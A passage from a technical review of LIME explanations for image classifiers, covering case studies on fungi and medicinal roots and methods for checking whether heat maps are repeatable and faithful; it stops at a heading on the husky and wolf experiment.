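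In *Deep learning image analysis for filamentous fungi taxonomic classification*, the maps raised suspicions about the classifier. The researchers grew 606 soil fungi in Petri dishes, identified them from their DNA and scanned up to 12 dishes at a time. They cut the scans into one picture per dish and trained several versions of DenseNet-169, a convolutional network. The version with a separate classifier for each taxonomic rank was 83% accurate for phylum, 56% for class and 49% for order, but a few common groups inflated these figures. The Matthews correlation coefficient accounts for this imbalance and is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On this measure, the same version scored only 0.30, 0.22 and 0.21.

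The researchers applied LIME to another version, a single network for all six ranks, which generally performed worse. They looked at fungi that it had classified correctly for at least five ranks, so we can learn little from the maps about its many mistakes. They used quickshift regions and 1,000 perturbed images. For *Apiotrichum dulcitum*, the maps for phylum and class marked the full outline of the colony, while those for lower ranks marked a thinner outline and structures on its surface. The researchers suggest that the full outline reflects how fast the fungus grows. This again infers a property from a location in the image. The cultures had grown for about 10 to 20 days, so a colony's size could also reflect its age.

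Some maps also marked the agar and the rim. The researchers suggested that the network was using the handwriting on a few dishes or the position of the dish in the scanner. Either could help if certain fungi tended to come from dishes with writing or from particular positions. The researchers did not test these ideas, and they say that the contribution of each area remains unknown. They recommend Grad-CAM for future work, but that would produce another map. A more direct test would be to erase the handwriting or crop the pictures to the colony, then measure the accuracy again.

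Jung, Kim and colleagues (2023) used LIME in *Development of a classification model for Cynanchum wilfordii and Cynanchum auriculatum*, a study of two medicinal plants whose sliced roots look very similar. They took 800 photographs of the sliced roots and added altered copies to bring the total to about 3,200. They trained two convolutional networks, Inception-ResNet and VGGnet-19, and applied LIME to Inception-ResNet with about 250 SLIC regions per picture. The maps marked parts of the root, but also patches of reflected light in the background.

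Jung and colleagues then blackened everything except the root and trained new networks on these pictures. They tested each network on both kinds of picture, with the following accuracies:

| Background in training | Background in testing | Inception-ResNet | VGGnet-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.855 | 0.811 |
| Original | Black | 0.641 | 0.671 |
| Black | Black | 0.862 | 0.805 |
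| Black | Original | 0.821 | 0.742 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Inception-ResNet lost 21 percentage points without the original background, which supports this reading of the map. The version trained on black backgrounds was as accurate on black-background pictures as the original version was on original pictures, so the roots alone contained enough information for that level of accuracy. All of these accuracies may be too high, because copies of the same photograph could have ended up in both the training and validation sets if Jung and colleagues made the altered copies before dividing the pictures.

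The test also removed the reflections and introduced a black background at the same time, and black backgrounds were absent from the first network's training images. An unfamiliar background alone may not reduce accuracy so much, since the network trained on black backgrounds lost only 4 points on the original ones, but the two networks may differ in how well they handle unfamiliar backgrounds. Swapping the backgrounds of the two species would keep the reflections but break their link with the label. If accuracy then fell well below one half, the network would be relying on the background more than the root.

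Jung and colleagues also concluded from the maps that the surface of the root mattered more than its centre, perhaps because of the overall shape of the slice. They did not test this second conclusion. The marked regions include the colour and texture of the root's skin as well as its outline, and blackening the background made that outline one of the sharpest edges in the picture.

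## Checking that the map is repeatable

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph usually produce different maps. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a picture that Inception-v3 labelled "Egyptian cat" with a probability of 0.45. Some regions that were among the five most positive in one run had negative coefficients in another. A reader with only one of these maps couldn't tell which regions would stay positive in another run.

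### Why maps of the same photograph differ

The most familiar cause of differences between maps is that LIME chooses at random which regions to hide, so each run fits the regression to different perturbed images. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, distinguish this from uncertainty due to the user's settings and to variation in the classifier itself.

The segmentation can be random too. Quickshift uses a random seed, and by default the Python package LIME draws a new one for each run. If the borders move, region 14 in one run is a different region from region 14 in the next, so their coefficients can't be meaningfully compared. Tan and colleagues fixed this seed in their experiments so that only the perturbed images varied.

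Two people who choose different settings will get different maps, even though the settings aren't random. Tan and colleagues compared maps made with six fills: mean colour, black, white, red, blue and yellow. The average Jaccard index of the top regions stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 perturbed images. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, but more images wouldn't remove the rest, because the coefficients converge to different values for each fill.

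Small changes to the photograph, such as cropping a few pixels, can alter both the region borders and the class score. Reusing the original borders on the cropped photograph separates the two effects. If the map still changes by more than it does between runs on the same photograph, the classifier probably responds differently to the two versions, which is not a fault of LIME.

### The sampling error of a coefficient

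A simple rule of thumb gives the standard error of a coefficient, which is the typical distance between its value in one run and the value it would reach with unlimited images:

standard error ≈ 2 × s / √n

Here n is the number of perturbed images and s is the residual standard deviation, the typical size of the surrogate's errors. The rule assumes that each region is visible in half of the images and that there are many more images than regions. LIME's default weights raise the result by about 2%.

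Users can calculate s by multiplying the standard deviation of the class scores by √(1 − R²). If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and R² is 0.56, s is 0.20. The surrogate's errors come from interactions between regions, which a linear model can't represent, rather than from randomness in the classifier, which gives the same image the same score every time. If the classifier's score were an exact weighted sum of the regions, s would be zero and every run would agree, apart from a slight effect of the penalty.

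When s is 0.20, the standard error of a coefficient is 0.013 with 1,000 images and 0.04 with 100. Both are too large to reliably rank two regions whose coefficients are 0.05 and 0.04. The standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 0.018 with 1,000 images, so LIME would put the regions in the wrong order in about 29% of runs with 1,000 images and about 43% with 100. It would take about 12,800 images for the difference to be twice its standard error.

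Sampling error can also cause a map to highlight regions that don't matter. If none of 60 regions had any effect on average but s were still 0.20, the largest coefficient in a run of 1,000 images would typically be about 0.03. The package's default display would mark that region and four others.

A sum of coefficients is less certain than a single coefficient. The sum for 40 background regions has a standard error of √40 × 0.013, or about 0.08, so a background total of 0.10 from one run is weak evidence that the classifier uses the background.

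Finer segmentations give less repeatable maps, even though the number of regions doesn't appear in the rule. When Telnoff and colleagues placed a grid around the text boxes on their scanned pages, agreement between runs fell from 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.76 with 10 by 10 and 0.69 with 20 by 10. One likely reason is that dividing the same evidence among more regions makes the coefficients smaller and closer together, while the error in each stays about the same. If doubling the number of regions halves the coefficients, it takes four times as many images to distinguish them equally well.

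### A bound for the worst case

Garreau and Mardaoui's proof in *What does LIME really see in images?* includes a formula for the number of images that guarantees accurate coefficients:

n ≳ max(M, M²) × ε⁻² × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η)

With this many images, the whole set of coefficients is within distance ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − η. M is an upper bound on the classifier's score (1 for a probability), d is the number of regions and ν is the kernel width. The symbol ≳ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. Because d is raised to the seventh power, doubling the number of regions multiplies the number of images needed by at least 128. For 60 regions, the default width of 0.25, an ε of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, the formula gives about 10⁴³ images.

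Nobody needs that many perturbed images, because the guarantee gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one, and it covers every classifier with bounded scores, including the worst case. Much of the total comes from the factor e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. This factor equals 1/w⁸, where w is the smallest weight the kernel can give an image, about 0.0003, although typical perturbed images have weights near 0.5.

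Garreau and Mardaoui call the control "quite poor" when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. In their handwritten-digit experiments, 1,000 images were enough to come close to the predicted limits. The rule of thumb is a better guide to how many images a photograph needs, because it uses the surrogate's actual errors.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The Jaccard index compares the sets of top regions from two runs. Two top-five lists that share four regions score 4/6, or 0.67, so replacing one region lowers the score by a third. The index ignores order within the lists, which is why Zhou, Hooker and Wang calculate it separately for the top one, top two and so on up to five. Longer lists also score higher by chance. With 60 regions, unrelated lists score about 0.05 on average for the top five and about 0.20 for the top 20.

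Kendall's W measures how well several runs agree on the order of the regions:

W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

Here m is the number of runs and k is the number of regions. To find S, the user adds up each region's ranks over all the runs, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squared differences. W is 1 if every run gives the same order, and about 0.1 on average for ten unrelated rankings.

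Lindl and colleagues found an agreement of W = 0.89 for ordinary LIME over ten runs with the segmentation held fixed, but they included only the ten regions with the largest average coefficients. Telnoff and colleagues included all the regions and found a much lower agreement of 0.43 with quickshift. Many of these regions may have coefficients near zero, which would leave their order largely to chance. The two studies also used different images, fills and kernels, so their results don't conflict.

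### A procedure with ten seeds

The following procedure shows which parts of a map survive a new draw of perturbed images:

1. Compute the regions once and reuse them in every run.
2. Run LIME with ten different seeds and 1,000 images per run, and save all the coefficients.
3. Calculate each region's mean coefficient and its standard deviation across the runs, and count how often the region is in the top five.
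4. If the top five still vary, raise the number of images to 4,000 per run, which halves the standard error, and repeat.
5. Stop when the same regions recur in nearly every run, or when the regions that still change places have almost equal means.
6. Draw the heat map from the mean coefficients and report which regions recurred.

In an invented example, a bird's head and body are among the top five regions in all ten runs, and the water is in nine. Various patches of reeds and sky fill the other places, but none appears more than five times. The caption can name the head, body and water as recurring regions, but it shouldn't name any one patch of reeds, even if that patch looks prominent in one map.

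Averaging ten runs of 1,000 images is about as precise as one run of 10,000, so the mean coefficients have a standard error of about 0.004 if s is 0.20. Ten runs take less than a minute at the 4.4 seconds per map that Lindl and colleagues measured for ordinary LIME.

The user can then repeat the procedure with another segmentation or fill. These results belong in separate maps, because averaging maps made with black and mean-colour fills would hide the difference that shows whether a uniform background matters.

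### Versions of LIME designed for stability

S-LIME chooses the number of perturbed images automatically. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates most strongly with the remaining error. Before each addition, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up with a new set of images. If not, it calculates a larger number and starts again:

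n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Z_α is the lead the test requires and Z_p is the observed lead, both in standard errors. If the observed lead is half the required one, S-LIME needs four times as many images. S-LIME also needs a limit on the number of images, because two equally important features would otherwise keep it running indefinitely.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang tested S-LIME on medical records and measurements, not images. For a classifier of breast tumours, 20 runs of LIME with 1,000 samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.61 for the top feature, while S-LIME reached 1 with up to 10,000 samples. For a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, S-LIME, with a limit of 100,000 samples, raised the index for the top five features from 0.26 to 1 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. Much of this stability comes from the extra samples. A user of ordinary LIME can also request more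 samples, so the main advantage of S-LIME is its rule for when to stop sampling.

Deterministic LIME, proposed by Zafar and Khan, avoids random samples. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the case being explained and fits the linear model to the real examples in it, so repeated runs give identical results. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which presents a method for small datasets that also uses real examples, reports one comparison in which deterministic LIME had a Jaccard index of 1, against 0.97 for S-LIME and 0.79 for ordinary LIME.

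This approach suits tables better than photographs, because a region in one photograph has no counterpart in another. It also needs the training data, and Tan and colleagues warn that the examples in a cluster may not describe the classifier well near the case being explained. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) included deterministic LIME and S-LIME in a comparison on drone images of harbour seals. It scored how well the maps matched the animals, which doesn't show whether repeated runs agreed.

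SLICE, which Bora and colleagues developed specifically for images, resamples the perturbed images 10,000 times, refits the surrogate each time and identifies regions whose coefficients change sign. It leaves these regions permanently visible and repeats the process with the others. SLICE also replaces the usual fill with a blur, choosing the blur strength at which a linear surrogate fits best.

Bora and colleagues ran SLICE and LIME 20 times on each of 100 photographs with two networks. Their consistency score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how stable the regions' signs and ranks are, with the top region getting most of the weight for ranks. The supplement to *SLICE* reports median gains over LIME of 0.60 to 0.76, and SLICE scored lower in only one of the 200 combinations of photograph and network. SLICE took about four times as long as LIME. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* (Bandyopadhyay,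 Bindra and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the gain in consistency. It also found that ordinary LIME's maps often overlapped better with the objects' outlines, though that overlap measures plausibility. The study's alternative, GRID-LIME, improves stability by using a regular grid.

Most of SLICE's gain comes from the blur. The full method beat a version with only the blur by a median of 0.01 to 0.02 with ResNet-50, although the gap was 0.20 to 0.22 with Inception-v3. The version without the blur trailed the full method by more than 0.50 on both networks. Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with a version of LIME that blacks regions out, a much harsher change than the package's default. The blurs they illustrate have a standard deviation of one pixel or less, which would leave most animals easily recognisable. A SLICE map therefore shows which regions matter when they lose a little sharpness.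 Like a map made with mean-colour fills, it could miss a network's reliance on smooth snow.

Removing regions whose coefficients change sign between runs can also hide a shortcut the network relies on. The 30 patches of reeds that together added 0.30 to the score for "bittern" contributed only 0.01 each. With a standard error of 0.013, each coefficient would be negative in about one run in five, so SLICE might discard all 30 patches.

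Tan and colleagues found that GLIME, which hides fewer regions in each image, gave stable maps with 200 to 400 images. LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 images, but these LIME runs again used the L2 distance, so the result doesn't describe the package's default. Tan and colleagues also proved an upper bound for each method and concluded that GLIME converges exponentially faster. But a difference between upper bounds doesn't necessarily mean that the methods differ by as much, and Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME with the cosine distance doesn't grow exponentially with the number of regions.

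### Repeatable maps can still be wrong

Tan and colleagues' results show that repeatability can mean very little. For each kernel width, the table gives the Jaccard index of the top 20 regions for the version of GLIME that hides regions, and the share of regions that its formula hides.

| Kernel width | Regions hidden | 128 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
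| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Agreement is highest at the width where the formula hides almost nothing. With 60 regions and 1,024 images, fewer than one run in a hundred would hide any region at all. In the other runs, every image would be the complete photograph, so the regression would have nothing to estimate. If the program followed the formula, the near-perfect agreement may only reflect how it orders tied regions.

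Fixing the seed makes LIME draw the same perturbed images each time, so the maps are identical, but the coefficients keep whatever error the first draw gave them. If that draw ranks a region with a true coefficient of 0.04 above one with 0.05, every repetition will do the same. Publishing the seed lets others reproduce a figure, but only runs with different seeds show how much the figure depends on which perturbed images were drawn.

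Prior information can also make the maps more consistent between runs. BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, combines the perturbed images with a prior estimate of each region's importance, which Bora and colleagues took from Grad-CAM. Because the prior is the same in every run, it makes the maps more similar even if it is wrong.

Comparing maps from ten seeds reveals only random error, even with very large samples. If a mean-colour fill makes snow disappear from one map, the snow will be missing from all ten.

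## Checking that the map is faithful to the classifier

Faithfulness is harder to check than repeatability because nobody knows what the classifier used in an ordinary photograph, so there is no correct answer to compare the map with. Researchers therefore use indirect checks, or build artificial cases in which they control what the classifier uses. Bent and colleagues advise ecologists not to judge explanations by eye alone but also to test them, for example by changing the images.

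### The fit of the surrogate

LIME supplies one check itself. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the class scores:

R² = 1 − Σ_i π_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i π_i (y_i − ȳ)²

As in the regression, y_i is the class score of perturbed image i and π_i is its weight. ŷ_i is the surrogate's score for the same image, and ȳ is the weighted average of the classifier's scores. The definition in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that the sum in the numerator is the same weighted squared error that LIME minimises when it fits the surrogate. R² therefore measures how far the regression reduced that error.

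If R² is 0.3, the separate effects of the regions account for only 30% of the variation, and the rest comes from interactions. Each coefficient is still an average effect, but the effect of hiding a region varies widely with which other regions are visible. If the interactions are mainly between parts of the animal, running LIME again with the whole animal as one region may raise R².

R² also tends to be too high, because LIME calculates it on the same images it used for the fit. Even if the scores were unrelated to the regions, an unpenalised regression would give an average R² of about d/(n − 1), where d is the number of regions and n the number of images. With 1,000 images, that is 0.06 for 60 regions and 0.20 for 200. With the 150 images that Xplique uses by default, it is 0.40 for 60 regions. The user can avoid this bias by making a few hundred new perturbed images and calculating R²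 on those.

A high R² shows only that the surrogate fits the classifier's scores on the perturbed images. Suppose a classifier's score starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.60 for a fox and 0.30 for snow, and LIME fills hidden regions with their mean colour. The filled snow still looks like snow, so the score is 0.95 with the fox visible and 0.35 with it hidden. A surrogate of 0.35 + 0.60 × fox + 0 × snow fits these scores with an R² of 1, but the map leaves out the snow, which is a third of the evidence the classifier used.

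### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion tests, which Telnoff and colleagues used on scanned pages, check a map's ranking of the regions. Deletion hides the regions one at a time, starting with the largest coefficient, and insertion restores them to a filled image in the same order. Plotting the class score after each step gives a curve, and software usually reports the area under it. This area is close to the average score across the steps, and should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

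In an invented example, a classifier starts from 0.05 and adds 0.40 for water, 0.30 for a duck's head, 0.15 for its body and nothing for the sky. Map A ranks the regions head, body, water, sky. Map B ranks them water, head, body, sky.

| Regions hidden or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
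| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Map B does better on both tests, although a biologist would probably prefer map A.

The deletion test works only if the fill removes the water. If the fill looks like water, hiding that region doesn't change the score. The deletion averages become 0.57 for map A and 0.66 for map B, so the test favours the wrong map. LIME would make the same mistake with this fill, so its map and the test would agree despite the error. This agreement is guaranteed for a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, because hiding a region lowers the score by exactly that region's LIME coefficient. LIME's order is then the best possible one for a deletion test with the same regions and fill. Using a different fill makes the test more independent of LIME.

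Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test also depends heavily on the fill. They tested more than 15 methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They also proved that the ranking can change with the fill even when the model is a weighted sum of pixels. Blackening a pixel removes its weight times its brightness from the sum, so the best deletion order follows that product, which integrated gradients gives. Adding random noise to a pixel leaves its brightness in place, and the best order then follows the weights alone.

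The insertion test gave more consistent rankings across 11 fills than the deletion test, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. It starts from an image with no real content, and 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the network normally handles. They suspect that it gives the highest score to whichever method makes the picture look normal soonest. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from more ordinary images. They also found that the network still made confident predictions for most of the completely filled images. They propose computing a separate fill for each network that brings the network's last features close to zero.

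Redundant evidence is also a problem for the test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that if either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing the first changes nothing, so that feature wrongly appears useless. In the invented example of a mallard that the classifier recognised from either the bird or the water, removing either one leaves the score at 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.05.

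A deletion score also means little unless it is compared with the score for a random order. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the 10% of each picture that an attribution method ranked highest and measured the fall in the class score. It also pasted the same 10% onto a black image and measured the rise. The table compares LIME with a random 10% on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet (Tiny ImageNet).

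| Collection | Fall after removal, LIME | Fall, random | Rise on black, LIME | Rise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62% | 1% | 61% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27% | 65% | 13% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43% | 67% | 11% | 0% |

On both collections of photographs, removing random pixels lowered the score far more than removing LIME's choice did. Of the ten methods tested, LIME produced the smallest fall but the second-largest rise. This contradiction probably arises because LIME selects connected regions. Removing a few of them leaves the rest of the picture intact, while removing a random 10% scatters damage across all of it. On a black background, a connected region may still show an ear or a wheel, but scattered pixels show nothing recognisable.

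He, Chen and colleagues attribute the high random scores to unnatural images. Their detector flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 pictures as unusual, 64% of those with parts removed, and nearly all of those on a black background.

A fairer control for LIME would remove random regions from the same segmentation. Jain and colleagues used this control on their ResNet-50, and LIME did no better than random when the removed regions were filled with strong colours. A team could hide LIME's top five regions in each of 100 photographs, then instead hide five random regions of similar total size, and compare the average falls in the classifier's score.

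### Overlap with the animal

Many studies instead measure how well the map matches the animal. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard coefficient, which Schallner and colleagues used on blood cells.

Kumar and Kondaveeti (2024), in *Towards transparency in AI*, compared six pretrained networks on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs. EfficientNetB0 had both the highest accuracy, 99.51%, and the highest IoU, 0.43. InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet201 were also accurate but had lower IoU scores, which Kumar and Kondaveeti took as a reason to doubt their trustworthiness.

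An IoU of 0.43 can describe very different maps. Marked regions that lie entirely on the bird and cover 43% of it give this score. So do regions that are as large as the bird and have 60% of their area on it (60/140), but then 40% of the marked area is background. If a network identifies a species from its bill alone, a perfectly faithful map would have a very low IoU. The number of regions displayed also affects the score, since five small regions can't cover a large bird.

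More fundamentally, the score compares the map with the bird's outline, not with the classifier's behaviour. If a network relies on reeds, a LIME map that correctly marks the reeds gets a low IoU, even though the fault is the network's, while a map that wrongly marks the bird gets a high one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement supports only a map's plausibility. A low IoU may be a reason to look more closely at a network, but a high IoU doesn't show that the network uses the bird.

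*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared attribution methods, running LIME with 80 superpixels and 1,000 perturbed images. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of the map falls on the object, LIME scored 0.926, against 0.789 for SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and 0.556 for a plain gradient. In a pixel-flipping test, a form of deletion test in which lower is better, LIME scored 6.37, SmoothGrad 6.05 and the plain gradient 6.33. LIME was much better than the plain gradient at pointing to the object but no better at finding the pixels that the network needed. This may be partly because LIME gives all the pixels in a region the same value, so their order within the region is arbitrary.

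Conversely, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that some attribution methods did well on a deletion test even though they located objects poorly.

### Det-LIME and a built-in overlap

Overlap scores are even less informative if the method uses the animal's position to draw the map. Zhou, Johnston and Bent designed Det-LIME for object detectors, which draw a box around each animal they find. Det-LIME hides regions, measures how well the original detections survive, and fits the usual linear surrogate. It then adjusts the coefficients before drawing the map. For one detection, the value at a pixel is:

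β_j × w × (share of region j inside the box) × exp(−3d/r)

β_j is the coefficient of region j, w is the weight of the detection, d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the box and r is the length of the box's diagonal. If a region lies entirely outside the box, its share is zero, so its coefficient cannot affect the map however much the detector relies on it. The last factor favours the middle of the box. It is 1 at the centre and 0.22 at a corner.

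Zhou, Johnston and Bent compared Det-LIME with ordinary LIME, S-LIME and deterministic LIME on drone images of harbour seals and penguins. They measured what share of each map's stronger pixels fell inside a hand-drawn box, and how often the strongest pixel fell inside it. The other methods explain only one detection per image, so the fairest comparison uses only those detections (75 seals and 279 penguins).

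| Method | Seals, share in box | Seals, peak in box | Penguins, share in box | Penguins, peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 22% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| S-LIME | 36% | 23% | 35% | 29% |
| Deterministic LIME | 37% | 52% | 40% | 36% |
| Det-LIME | 52% | 96% | 40% | 99% |

The formula alone could produce much of Det-LIME's lead, because a good detector's boxes lie close to the hand-drawn ones. Even with this advantage, Det-LIME's share for penguins was no higher than that of deterministic LIME. Zhou, Johnston and Bent did not test the parts of their method separately, and they leave deletion and insertion tests to future work. A simple control would replace the coefficients with random positive numbers and keep the rest of the formula. If the strongest pixel still fell in the box most of the time, we could learn little about the detector from the score.

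One suggested use of Det-LIME is to find detections that depend on habitat. The maps can show the influence of ice inside the detection box or in a region that crosses its edge, and in one case they helped explain why the detector mistook black ice for a seal. They cannot show the influence of a distant shoreline. The coefficients before the adjustment are the place to look for that.

### Altered bird photographs

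The most convincing checks are those in which researchers control what evidence the classifier can use. Ribeiro, the first author of the original LIME paper, helped design one in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The team collected 1,200 photographs from Flickr for each of several easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each experiment, they took two species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label.

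They then chose one of the two new labels and altered every photograph that had it. They blurred the outer part of the picture, dimmed its centre, shifted the colours in a strip, added noise to a strip, or printed a watermark. A network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration, because the reassigned labels no longer depended on the animal. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier planted backgrounds that matched the labels, but the animals in their pictures also predicted the labels, so a network could have used either.

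Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A faithful map for one of these should place nearly all its weight in the area where the alteration could appear. The researchers tested LIME (with its default settings and quickshift regions), Grad-CAM, a version of SHAP and two gradient-based methods, and none did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its weight in areas that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have placed 40% there.

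Sampling error may account for part of LIME's shortfall, because the score adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. Suppose a watermark region has a coefficient of 0.50 and 50 other regions have no effect. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.013, the estimates for the other 50 will typically be about 0.01 above or below zero. Their absolute values add up to about 0.50, so the watermark gets only half the total, even though it stands out on the map. Using more perturbed images would reduce the sampling error and raise the watermark's share.

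Using more images won't help LIME show that a classifier relies on the absence of a feature. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the network based its answer on its absence. LIME works by hiding regions of an image, so it can remove a watermark but not add one. Similarly, if a classifier identified a plain-winged bird by its lack of a wing bar, no region of the map would represent the missing bar.

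The maps also did not reliably give more weight to the alteration as the networks learned to depend on it, or when it was more visible. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing any such method before use, by training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. A camera-trap team could shuffle the labels of two species, print a small date on the pictures with one label and train a network on them. If LIME misses the date with the team's usual regions, fill and number of images, it could also miss a similar mark that the real classifier relies on.

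### Synthetic birds made of parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used artificial birds in *FunnyBirds*. They drew four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and used 50 of these as species. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Because a program draws each scene, it can omit a beak without leaving a grey patch. Some of the training images also lacked parts, so the networks had been trained on incomplete birds.

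The main result for LIME is its completeness score, which combines several tests. Keeping only the parts LIME marked should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. LIME should also not mark parts or background objects that have little effect on the classifier's score. Another test compares the marked parts with sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

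| Network | Prediction preserved | Prediction changed | Unimportant items left unmarked | Completeness, LIME | Completeness, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

LIME did as well as Grad-CAM or better on all three networks. On ResNet-50, however, it marked 22% of the items that hardly mattered.

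*FunnyBirds* also gives LIME a score of 0 for correctness, which concerns the relative importance of the parts, and 0 for contrastivity, which concerns differences between species. These zeros lower LIME's overall average to about 0.3. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's map as a yes-or-no mask, like the default display in the Python package. A mask shows which regions matter but not how much, so the zeros don't measure LIME's coefficients.

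Methods that did assign an amount of importance to each part often ranked the parts badly. The correctness score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between a part's importance on the map and the effect of removing it, so 0.5 means no correlation. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.59 and Grad-CAM scored 0.55, which correspond to correlations of 0.18 and 0.10.

These networks also depended very little on the background. At least 98% of the background objects could disappear without lowering the score by 5% or more. LIME's good results therefore show that it can find the important parts of a bird when the classifier uses the bird, but not that it would expose a classifier that uses the background.

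### Maps that should follow a trend

Because removing random regions lowered photographs' class scores more than removing the regions that most attribution methods marked, He, Chen and colleagues designed tests that grade a map without hiding any regions. In one, they added a white square to the corner of 5% of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same label. They saved the network at intervals as it learned the association. If a map is faithful, the share of the square that it marks should rise along with the probability of that label. In another, they gradually revealed the square to a network that had already learned the association. The last test used no square and checked whether the maps changed most at the stages of training when the network's error changed most.

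Each test produces a correlation, where 1 means that the map and the network change in step. On Tiny ImageNet, LIME and KernelSHAP did worst of the ten methods. On CIFAR-10, the best three methods, which did not include LIME, averaged between 0.62 and 0.71. LIME's results on CIFAR-10 improved with more regions and more perturbed images, but the gains were small beyond about 70 regions or 500 images.

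The first test may underrate LIME because LIME marks whole regions. On Tiny ImageNet the square measured 8 by 8 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture, so it could easily fit inside one superpixel. The map would then mark either all of the square or none of it, and the square's share of the weight would jump instead of rising gradually. The correlation also ignores the size of that share, so a map on which it rose from 1% to 2% could score as well as one on which it rose from 0% to 100%. These tests are therefore better for comparing methods or settings than for deciding whether to trust a particular map.

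### Agreement between LIME and Grad-CAM

Many studies compare a LIME map with one from Grad-CAM or a similar method. *On Thin Ice*, for example, examines a harbour seal detector using LIME, two relatives of Grad-CAM and direct changes to the images. Grad-CAM uses neither superpixels nor a fill, so if it highlights the same place as LIME, the result is less likely to come from a badly placed region border or an odd-looking black patch.

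But LIME and Grad-CAM can also both be wrong. Suppose a network relies on both a fox and the snow around it. LIME with a mean-colour fill highlights the fox and misses the snow. Grad-CAM uses the last feature maps, where each value depends on a large part of the photograph, so a high value at the fox's position may depend heavily on the surrounding snow. Both maps then highlight the fox, for unrelated reasons, and neither shows that the snow mattered. Both methods could also miss a colour cast over the whole picture or the absence of a wing bar.

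Some agreement is also likely by chance, because animals are often near the centre of the frame. The user can estimate this by comparing the LIME map of each photograph with the Grad-CAM map of a different one. If those pairs agree almost as well as the matching pairs, the agreement is weak evidence about individual predictions. The user can also give the network random weights and make both maps again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a check for gradient-based methods, whose maps should change substantially. If LIME and Grad-CAM still highlight the animal, their maps reflect the picture rather than anything the network learned.

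When two maps disagree, at least one gives an incomplete account, but the disagreement doesn't show which. He, Chen and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method on a program that detects flaws in computer code. For the same function name, one method found positive evidence, another negative evidence and the third almost none. Maps from Grad-CAM's relatives also depend on the layer used. Zhou, Johnston and Bent found that the quality of their LayerCAM maps varied with the layer, so anyone comparing such a map with LIME's should choose the layer beforehand rather than pick the one that agrees best.

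## Judging from heat maps whether the classifier learned the right features

Even when a heat map is repeatable and faithful, someone has to judge whether the classifier recognises the species by the right features. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them classifiers with known flaws. How well they did depended largely on how visible the flaw was and whether they knew what to look for.

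### The husky and wolf experiment

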